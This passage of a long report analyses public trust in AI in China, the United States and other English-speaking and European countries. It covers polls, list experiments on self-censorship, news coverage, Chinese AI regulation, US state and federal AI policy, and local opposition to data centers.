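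Chinese media do publish critical reporting on AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* counts dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, a 2024 academic study, treats AI as a subject that leaves Chinese journalists some room for criticism. A reporter who writes about an unfair delivery algorithm is criticising a company, which is safer than criticising the party.

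The evidence that media coverage changes attitudes to AI is weak. *Dataset for Study on Media Exposure and AI-Related Attitudes* (Zhou and Rui, 2025) combines an analysis of 1,632 Chinese media items on AI in healthcare with an online survey of 299 people. Respondents who had seen more coverage were more positive about medical AI, partly because they thought it less risky. The link was weaker among people who used medical AI a lot, as one would expect if coverage matters most to people without experience of their own. But the survey is small, and people who already like medical AI may read more about it.

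Comparison with other countries suggests that state messaging doesn't fully explain China's high trust. China's 9-point rise since 2023 is close to the average rise of 8 points in the other four countries, though China had less room to rise. None of those four has a comparable state campaign. In the survey that Axios reported, trust was slightly higher in India (77%), Nigeria (76%) and Thailand (73%) than in China (72%). Those governments promote AI too, but none of them controls the press to the same degree. Trust at China's level therefore doesn't require China's media system, though that system may still contribute to trust in China.

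The lack of an age gap in China fits the messaging explanation better. In Edelman's 2025 poll, 88% of Chinese respondents under 35 and 86% of those aged 55 and over trusted AI. In the United States, the figures were 40% and 23%. Messaging that reaches everyone could produce the Chinese pattern, but so could a sample whose older members are unusually comfortable online, or respondents of all ages giving the answer they think is expected.

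### High marks for everyone

Chinese respondents to Edelman's survey gave high ratings to almost everything. When asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, between 80% and 88% trusted each of 11 groups, including friends, chief executives, journalists and technology influencers. In Germany, the range was from 22% for influencers to 62% for "someone like me". The 87% of Chinese respondents who trusted AI itself therefore looks less remarkable, since 84% trusted influencers.

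Edelman also asked some questions as a choice between two opposite statements, so a habit of giving high ratings could not affect the answers. In one of these, 39% of Chinese respondents said that business leaders had not been honest with employees about AI and job cuts, although 83% had said they trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI. The two questions differ in content, but the gap suggests that the rating scale inflates Chinese answers.

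Chinese respondents are still more optimistic about AI in these forced-choice questions. In China, 71% say generative AI will improve most people's work lives, compared with 51% in Germany, 42% in Britain and 40% in the United States.

### Self-censorship and the list experiment

A forced choice can't correct for self-censorship, because one of the two answers may still look safer. Political scientists have a better tool, the list experiment, which estimates how common an opinion is without asking any respondent to reveal their own.

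The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Everyone reads a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. The first group's list has three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". The second group's list adds a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Because the groups are random, both should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. Suppose the first group's average is 1.5 and the second group's is 2.2. The extra 0.7 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 70% of people agree with it. If 94% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 24% of people are giving an answer they don't believe.

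The method hides each person's opinion unless they agree with every statement or with none, so researchers pick a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full. It also needs large samples. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error would be around 8 points, compared with 1 or 2 if the same people were asked directly.

For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran list experiments online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. In June, 94% of respondents said directly that they supported Xi, 91% that the government works for the people and 86% that China's system of government is the best they know. In the list experiments, support was between 65% and 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government and just over 50% for the system. On average, people overstated their support by more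 than 25 percentage points. Carter and colleagues think even the list experiments may overestimate support, since respondents could still have feared online surveillance.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found an exaggeration of 16 to 22 points, in a sample that Carter and colleagues describe as young, affluent and urban. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* found an exaggeration of 5 to 14 points, and most people still trusted the central government after correcting for it. An earlier experiment found no exaggeration, but Carter and colleagues point out that it took place in person, and that interviewers in such studies have seen people count the statements on their fingers.

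None of these experiments asked about AI, and using them to estimate real trust in AI gives very different results depending on the calculation. Subtracting 28.5 points, the largest average that Carter and colleagues report, leaves 58.5% of Chinese respondents trusting AI, still well above Germany's 39%. This assumes that self-censorship adds the same number of points whatever the topic. A second method assumes that the same share of doubters hide their view whatever the topic. If about 33% of people do not really support Xi and only 6% fail to say that they do, roughly four in five doubters hide their view. If people who distrust AI did the same, the 13% who did not give Edelman a trusting answer would represent about 70% of the population, and real trust would be slightly lower than in the United States.

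The high level of trust in AI reported in China is reliable only if people there find it much easier to admit doubts about AI than doubts about Xi Jinping, and there is good evidence that they do.

### Worries that Chinese people express openly

People often complain about AI on Weibo, a large Chinese social network. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) collected 595,403 posts from January 2023 to September 2024 and used language models to pick out those about AI's effects on society and classify their tone. Of the posts on misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), 83% were negative, compared with 68% of those on fairness and ethics and 64% of those on privacy and data security. The model that classified tone matched human coders 80% of the time.

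These percentages show that complaining about AI in public is ordinary on Weibo, but not that most users dislike AI. Few people would write a positive post about deepfakes, and most posts about work and productivity, the most common subject, were neutral. Censors may delete posts that blame the government, so it is probably safer to complain about scammers and companies.

People in China also report worries about AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) draws on home interviews conducted in 2024–2025 with a probability sample of 10,294 adults in 31 provinces. People who generally trusted automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI, a pattern the researchers call "vigilant trust". Many people who saw risks were still willing to use AI, and in some cases those who saw more risk were more willing.

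Lai and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One participant was comfortable with AI-written stories but sceptical of AI-written news. Another distrusted generative AI altogether because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. Several checked its answers against other sources.

Some people in China also worry about jobs and privacy. In Edelman's forced-choice question, 29% of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to damage most people's careers. Among those who rarely or never used AI, 28% gave data protection as a reason, though only 5% said they didn't trust the technology, compared with 43% in the United States. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024), a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences study of city residents, describes "technological anxiety" as widespread. The publication of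 this finding by a state institute suggests that the subject is not taboo.

With so much open criticism, it is hard to believe that four in five people who distrust AI hide their distrust. If people exaggerate their trust in AI by 5 to 14 points, as Nicholson and Huang found for trust in government, real trust among people like Edelman's respondents would be 73% to 82%. This is a guess, but a list experiment on AI could test it cheaply. Pollsters seem to see a similar boundary. Edelman asked Chinese respondents whether they were comfortable with their government's use of AI, but not whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about it.

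### Rising incomes and useful apps

Chinese people may also trust AI because they have benefited from recent technology. According to the World Bank, China's output per person, after inflation, is more than five times what it was in 2000, while America's has grown by about a third. Over the same period, phones became the normal way to pay, shop, hail a taxi and book a doctor's appointment. The 934 adults Lai and colleagues surveyed online were 29 years old on average and had used mobile internet for an average of 13 years, so they experienced new technology and rising living standards together.

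Edelman's income figures fit this account. Among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. That is lower than the figure for the richest quarter in Britain (38%), Germany (40%) or the United States (47%).

Brazil does not fit the income part of this explanation. Its output per person has grown only about as much as America's since 2000, yet 67% of Brazilians in the poll trusted AI and only 32% expected it to leave them behind. Fast growth may be one source of confidence in AI, but Brazilians' confidence must have other sources.

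Experience with AI itself is harder to assess. Lai and colleagues' survey found that people who trusted generative AI more also used it more often, with a moderate standardised coefficient of 0.31 after adjusting for age, education and other factors, but either the trust or the use could have come first. Three of the ten items in the trust scale are also conditional, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", and a person with serious doubts could easily agree with them. When the researchers analysed the parts of the scale together, higher scores on these three items were associated with less use, which suggests that they partly measure doubt.

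Ding and colleagues argue that most people know too little about AI to judge particular systems, so their general attitude to automated technology matters more. If so, good experiences with payment apps could raise trust in AI before people have used much of it.

### China's AI rules

China has regulated AI faster than almost any other country, mostly through binding rules from agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

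| Subject | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Platforms must register influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Providers must label content that could mislead people and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Public services must respect "core socialist values"; those able to influence opinion need a security assessment |
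| Content labels | September 2025 | AI-made content needs a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |
| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | Providers must warn users that they are talking to AI and must not encourage emotional dependence |

The companion rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact. Ordinary customer service, work and study assistants are exempt, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. When a user seems too dependent, the provider must show reminders, such as pop-ups, that the content comes from AI. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists the banned activities, starting with content that threatens national security or encourages subversion, then encouragement of self-harm. The list also includes excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. The Russian government newspaper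 Российская газета reports in *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) that five agencies published the rules in April and that large developers had begun switching off AI characters by early July.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement increased in 2026, with labels as a main target. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI as apps that the CAC penalised over labels. In September 2026, the CAC published the third version of its AI safety framework, which extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models.

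### Do the rules produce the trust?

Xinhua's claim that legal safeguards help explain Chinese optimism is convenient for the government, but it could be true. Ding and colleagues suggest that people may take more risks when they believe someone is protecting them, as drivers might go faster when wearing a seat belt. If Chinese people believe the government is controlling AI, they could notice its dangers and use it anyway. This would fit the finding that seeing risks doesn't always put people off. But Ding and colleagues propose this as theory, and their survey has no measurements from before and after a rule was introduced.

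The timing of Edelman's polls doesn't settle the matter either. Three of the five sets of rules were already in force in November 2023, so there is no earlier poll result for comparison. The labelling rules took effect about seven weeks before the 87% result. Over the same two years, however, trust rose by 10 points in Britain and 14 in Brazil, neither of which had a general AI law. China's trend therefore doesn't need a special explanation based on its laws.

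Public worry doesn't seem to have produced the rules. The CAC and other agencies adopted the synthetic media rules in November 2022, days before ChatGPT's release, so these can't be a response to alarm about chatbots. The CAC was probably already working on the labelling rules before the late-August 2024 surge of Weibo posts about deepfakes that Lai and colleagues found. It published the draft on 14 September, about two weeks after the surge, which is very little time to write national rules.

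The government chose to restrict AI companions even though people had been relatively positive about them. Emotional interaction with AI became a more common subject on Weibo between January 2023 and August 2024, and 27% of posts about it were positive, the second-highest share of any subject. Opinion may have changed by 2026.

Many of the rules serve aims the party had long before generative AI, especially control over information. The agencies pay special attention to systems that can influence public opinion, and the bans on political content have little to do with whether users trust a chatbot. Other provisions, such as the right to switch off recommendations, do protect users and could reassure them. China shows that a government can regulate AI heavily without strong public alarm. But it is weak evidence of how voters' trust or worry would affect regulation in a democracy, because Chinese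 officials don't have to win elections.

A more direct test would be to see whether Chinese people who trust the regulators also trust AI more, and whether that trust grows when a new rule takes effect. Edelman's poll can't be used for this because in China it left out the questions about government regulators.

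## The United States: rising use, persistent worry and limited federal law

In the United States, the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the share who are mainly worried about AI stayed the same. Large majorities say in polls that they want safety rules for AI companies, yet Congress has passed no general AI law. The American case therefore gives little support to the common ideas that people come to trust AI by using it and that public worry leads to AI laws. Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centers, where local opponents have stopped or slowed dozens of projects.

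### Use and worry since 2021

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement about AI. The latest answers come from 3,488 members of Pew's randomly recruited panel, surveyed in June 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tracks ChatGPT use over part of the same period. The table combines the two.

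| Year | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) | Use ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 34 |
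| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 | 44 |

Pew found that chatbot use among US adults rose from 33% in summer 2024 to 49% in February 2026, when 24% used a chatbot every day. The real growth may be a little larger, because Pew first asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and later asked whether they use one. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

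Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. News coverage is a likelier cause than personal experience, as it may be in the other English-speaking countries. Personal experience probably had little effect, since only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2023. Concern also rose more in the two age groups over 50, who use chatbots least, than among people under 30 (16 points in both older groups, compared with 13).

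Gallup runs a similar yearly survey with Bentley University. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans say AI does more harm than good, 9% say it does more good than harm, and 52% say it does equal amounts of each. The share who say it does more harm rose sharply from 31% in 2025, but is about the same as the 40% recorded in 2023. In both series, concern in 2026 is about where it was three years earlier, although far more people now use AI.

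The national figure has stayed flat while age groups have moved in opposite directions. Since 2024, the share who are mainly concerned has risen by 16 points among people under 30 and fallen by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a similar shift among adults under 30, 47% of whom now say AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

Worry about jobs is a likely reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, while the figure for people aged 50 to 64 rose only from 69% to 72%. Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. But people under 30 are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so their growing concern could come from using AI, from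 fear for their careers, or both.

### Why national trends cannot settle the question

Like the Melbourne team's two surveys, Pew's yearly series doesn't show whether the people who started using AI became more or less worried. In the following example of 100 imaginary adults, the totals and the number of users roughly match Pew's results, but the split of concern between users and non-users is invented.

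| Scenario | Users who are mainly concerned | Non-users who are mainly concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2024 | 10 of 33 (30%) | 41 of 67 (61%) | 51 |
| 2026, if nobody changes their mind | 20 of 49 (41%) | 31 of 51 (61%) | 51 |
| 2026, if use reassures people while news worries non-users | 15 of 49 (31%) | 37 of 51 (73%) | 52 |
| 2026, if use worries people while non-users calm down | 27 of 49 (55%) | 25 of 51 (49%) | 52 |

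All three outcomes would look the same in Pew's national series. Separate figures for users and non-users could also be misleading. Even if nobody changes their mind, concern among users rises from 30% to 41% because the 16 new users are more worried than the existing ones.

Pew could tell these outcomes apart by checking whether members of its panel who took up chatbots after 2024 became less concerned than similar members who did not. But McClain and Park report only yearly totals.

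### Finding AI useful and expecting harm

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 30% of US adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, that works out to about six in ten users who see a benefit. In the same survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

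Even if all of the 16% were people whose productivity had improved, that would leave 14% of adults, or more than a quarter of chatbot users, who find the tools helpful but do not expect AI to be good for society. This is the minimum, and the real figure is probably much larger.

Among people under 30, 66% used chatbots in February and 55% were mainly concerned about AI in June. The two groups must therefore have included at least 21% of people under 30 in common, or about a third of the chatbot users that age. This is only approximate because the surveys were four months apart.

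These views are compatible. A worker who sees a chatbot do an hour's work in one minute has good reason both to keep using it and to worry about jobs. If many people reason this way, better AI tools could increase both use and concern.

Americans also seem to trust their own use of AI more than anyone else's. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), their net trust in themselves to use AI responsibly was +16, compared with −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies. The only other positive scores were for family and friends.

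I have found no good direct comparison of trust between users and non-users, so age and place have to stand in for it.

Morning Consult found that 48% of rural adults and 48% of people aged 65 and over do not trust AI at all, roughly double the rates among urban residents and Millennials. Older people also use chatbots far less, so lower trust accompanies lower use, as it did in the Melbourne study. Young adults, however, use chatbots the most and expect the most harm to society. Use seems more closely related to willingness to rely on a chatbot than to optimism about AI.

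### Why half of adults stay away

In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was the most common, with 60% calling it a major reason, followed by concern about personal information (54%), doubts about accuracy (45%) and not knowing how to use chatbots (29%). Only 3% named fear of other people's judgement.

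Respondents could give several major reasons, so these groups overlap. Some people may also have lost interest because they distrust the tools. Still, better privacy rules or more accurate answers alone would not win over someone who sees no use for a chatbot.

Among adults who don't use chatbots, two thirds say they are unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, 16% say they are somewhat likely to and 5% say they are very or extremely likely to. If everyone who is at least somewhat likely to start did so, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

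### Who trusts the government to regulate AI

In Ipsos's spring 2025 survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, according to Stanford HAI. The exact level of trust is therefore uncertain, but it was below half in both surveys.

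Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI depends partly on who is president. Between 2024, under Joe Biden, and 2026, under Donald Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Because the two parties moved in opposite directions, the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%.

Americans have little trust in the government, but more of them fear that it will regulate AI too little than too much. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project covering all 50 states, 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared that it would go too far, while about a third were unsure. Fear of too little regulation was more common in every state.

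Support looks even stronger in polls about specific safeguards. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such a policy is easy to support when the poll question includes no drawbacks, so the 41% is probably a better guide to how many people hold a firm view.

### The fight over state laws

States have passed most of the country's AI laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. California and New York enacted laws in September and December 2025, respectively, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

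The main federal dispute has been over preemption, meaning the power of federal law to override state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate rejected the plan, as Common Dreams reports. The Trump administration then tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces:

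- In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's.

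None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. But pressure can still lead states to change their laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice.

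In June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a compromise draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of leading AI developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

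Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. The California and New York laws deal with two of the three areas, so their survival could depend on that change.

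### The White House accord

The administration moved towards oversight of AI in 2026, but only on a voluntary basis. In early June, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

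On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as its six signatories. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

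The deadlines were set later, at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. The companies promised to meet these dates, but no law requires them to.

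### Did public worry bring about the accord?

The accord came during a month of unusual public attention to AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a mid-September poll, and a Quinnipiac poll at the end of the month found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. With midterm elections five weeks away, Trump had an obvious reason to make an announcement about AI safety.

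But public attention to AI seems to have risen more than opinion has changed. In a February Pew survey, 63% of respondents already said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. The share expressing concern in Pew's yearly series had been about 50% since 2023, while Trump scrapped Biden's AI order and began his campaign against state laws. Steady worry cannot explain why the administration changed direction in mid-2026.

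The reasons officials gave also differ from the public's main priorities. Trump argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised him on AI, called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half give competing with China the same importance.

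Some of the clearest appeals to public trust came from outside government. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Earlier that month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned the administration that it could lose public trust through a lack of accountability. Companies and campaigners clearly think public opinion matters, but they also have their own reasons for saying so.

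Security incidents, or the fear of them, fit the accord's content better. The companies agreed to monitor their models so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". At the December meeting, officials also discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography. The reported commitments do not cover job losses, which worry far more people.

Lobbying is harder to assess because much of it happens in private. In at least one case, the lawsuit against Colorado, a company openly fought a state law, which the state then weakened. The accord is voluntary, which suits the companies but equally suits a president who dislikes regulation.

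AI has rarely been a deciding issue in elections, which may limit voters' influence over AI policy. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was seldom the headline issue in the midterms, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, according to the AP-NORC poll. The new Congress may well pass an AI law, but the general swing to the Democrats will probably have contributed more to its passage than worry about AI.

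### Data centers

Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, has had much faster results. Data Center Watch, which tracks the political risks to these projects, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly matched the whole of 2025, according to its *Q1 2026* (2026). In *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, Stan (2026) reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states.

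TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a quieter second quarter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion cancelled or delayed. Developers may still build the delayed projects, so these totals overstate the lasting loss.

Opponents of data centers have also changed the law. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, or temporary bans on construction. Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Other governors and state legislators hesitated to follow, but by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.

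Some governments now pause data center development before any developer has proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes pauses, including one in Cleveland, that give officials time to write rules on land use, water and electricity.

Residents have more power here because the decision is local. A developer usually needs permission for a particular site, often from a council whose members live nearby and depend on a small number of votes. A few hundred organized opponents can greatly influence such a council, whereas millions of mildly worried voters have little effect on Congress.

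It is less clear that distrust of AI drives opposition to data centers. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that most Americans oppose local construction, but people can object to higher electricity bills, water use or noise while using ChatGPT every day. Construction delays could eventually make AI services scarcer or more expensive, but they do not stop anyone in the same town from using a chatbot that runs on computers in another state.

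## Britain, Canada and Australia compared with Western Europe: the media explanation

People in Britain, Canada and Australia are more worried about AI than people in much of Western Europe, although the two groups of countries have similar incomes and political systems. A popular explanation is that English-language news about AI is more alarming. This is plausible, because experiments show that reading a single negative article can change people's views, at least briefly. But the two recent comparisons of AI news described below leave out continental Europe, so they can't show whether British coverage is more negative than Spanish coverage. The difference in opinion is also smaller and less consistent than pollsters imply when they describe an anxious "Anglosphere".

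### How large the difference is

In August 2025, the British polling company YouGov surveyed four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five Western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The table gives the lowest and highest national figures in each group.

| YouGov, online panels, August 2025 | English-speaking countries (%) | Western European countries (%) |
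|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits | 31–36 | 14–27 |
| Worried about AI's impact on their future career | 33–36 | 21–28 |
| Same, ages 18–29 | 40–49 | 23–38 |

The ranges don't overlap on any of these questions. Spaniards were the most positive, with 49% expecting more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 25–28% in the English-speaking countries.

The countries differed most over jobs and culture. Britain's net score for AI's effect on job security so far was −56, while Italy's was +6 and Spain's was +10. The scores for creative culture were −25 in Britain, +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain. All nine countries were positive about AI in healthcare.

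In Britain, excitement about AI products fell by 8 points in a year to 29%, while 62% were nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Ipsos places Britain in an "anxious anglophone" group that also includes Ireland and New Zealand. It found that 56% of people in Britain and 58% in New Zealand expect AI to make the job market worse within three to five years.

Morning Consult measures something narrower, whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives ChatGPT's net trust in 28 countries and concludes that distrust is concentrated in the rich English-speaking world. The four English-speaking countries average +10, only 10 points below the average for the six Western European countries in the list (+20). They are about 30 points below the average for all 24 other countries, but Nigeria (+80) and India (+73) raise that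 average.

Net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain between April 2025 and April 2026, the same as in Sweden and about the same as in Germany, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Laughlin also describes trust as rising outside the "Anglosphere", which leaves out the rise in Britain.

Morning Consult sells brand tracking, and in its report it warns AI companies that consumer distrust threatens their industry, which gives those companies a reason to buy the service. YouGov and Ipsos also sell research to businesses and public bodies. There is no sign that these commercial interests affect the numbers, but they do give the firms a reason to write striking headlines and sort countries into neat groups.

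Pew has no such clients, and it uses probability samples. The next table sets the 2025 results from Poushter and colleagues beside Laughlin's.

| Country | More concerned than excited about AI (%, Pew, Jan–June 2025) | Have heard or read a lot about AI (%, Pew, Jan–June 2025) | ChatGPT net trust (Morning Consult, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 47 | +18 |
| Australia | 49 | 44 | +7 |
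| Canada | 45 | 41 | +3 |
| Britain | 39 | 41 | +11 |
| Italy | 50 | 45 | +21 |
| Greece | 47 | 34 | – |
| Spain | 39 | 30 | +36 |
| France | 35 | 52 | +20 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 46 | +10 |
| Sweden | 31 | 46 | +11 |
| Germany | 29 | 51 | +22 |

On average, 46% of people in the English-speaking countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 38% in the other seven. But Italians were as concerned as Americans, Britons were as concerned as Spaniards, and Greeks were more concerned than Canadians.

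Italy is especially hard to classify because YouGov found Italians unusually relaxed about job security. They may worry about AI for other reasons. YouGov's online panel may also have missed many of the most worried Italians, whom Pew could reach by phone.

France doesn't fit well either. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 2026 survey of 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, but the French came next, ahead of the British. Pew's 2026 survey had a similar result. According to the Russian news site АПН (2026), 60% of people in France expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, almost the same as in Britain and Canada (61% in both). The figure was 68% in Greece and 76% in Australia.

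In Pew's data, Britain is close to France and Spain, so the United States, Canada and Australia stand out more clearly than Britain does. Any explanation based on the English language has to account for this.

### What the news coverage looks like

In August 2026, Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* said that alarming headlines and predictions of job losses were "clearly influencing the bad vibes" in America. This could explain the difference between countries only if news were more negative in the English-speaking ones and negative news made people worry.

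The amount of news about AI can't be the cause of the difference in concern. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 43% of people had heard or read a lot about AI in both the English-speaking countries and the seven European countries in the table. Germans and the French had heard more than Americans but were much less concerned. If the media explanation is right, the coverage must differ in tone or topics.

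*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models identified the moral of each story and rated the article as negative, neutral or positive. An estimated 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. North American stories more often had morals about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation.

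Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI. In North America, 41% of these were negative, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. North American journalists therefore seem to write more negatively in general, and they are slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

The researchers also compared articles with the same sentiment rating, which reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5. They took this as a sign that general negativity accounts for most of the gap. But a story that warns about AI will usually be rated negative because of the warning, so the adjustment removes part of the difference they wanted to explain. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence.

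If a gloomy news culture makes people worry, North Americans should also be unusually worried about other subjects in the news. Researchers could test this with a survey that covers AI alongside subjects such as gene editing and nuclear power.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied the topics of news coverage instead of its tone, and included Britain and Australia. They used a language model to find 12,385 English-language articles that reported at least one harm from AI, then sorted the harms into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms, which include inequality, appeared in 37% of these articles in the United States and Britain and 35% in Australia. The share was lower in India (29%) and Israel (25%), where people are also less worried.

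South Africa doesn't fit this pattern. Its outlets gave these harms the most attention (45%), yet only 30% of South Africans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. Across the six countries, the correlation between this kind of coverage and Pew's concern figures is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few countries. The coverage percentages also measure only which harms reporters emphasise, not how often they report harm, and the sample leaves out most paywalled articles.

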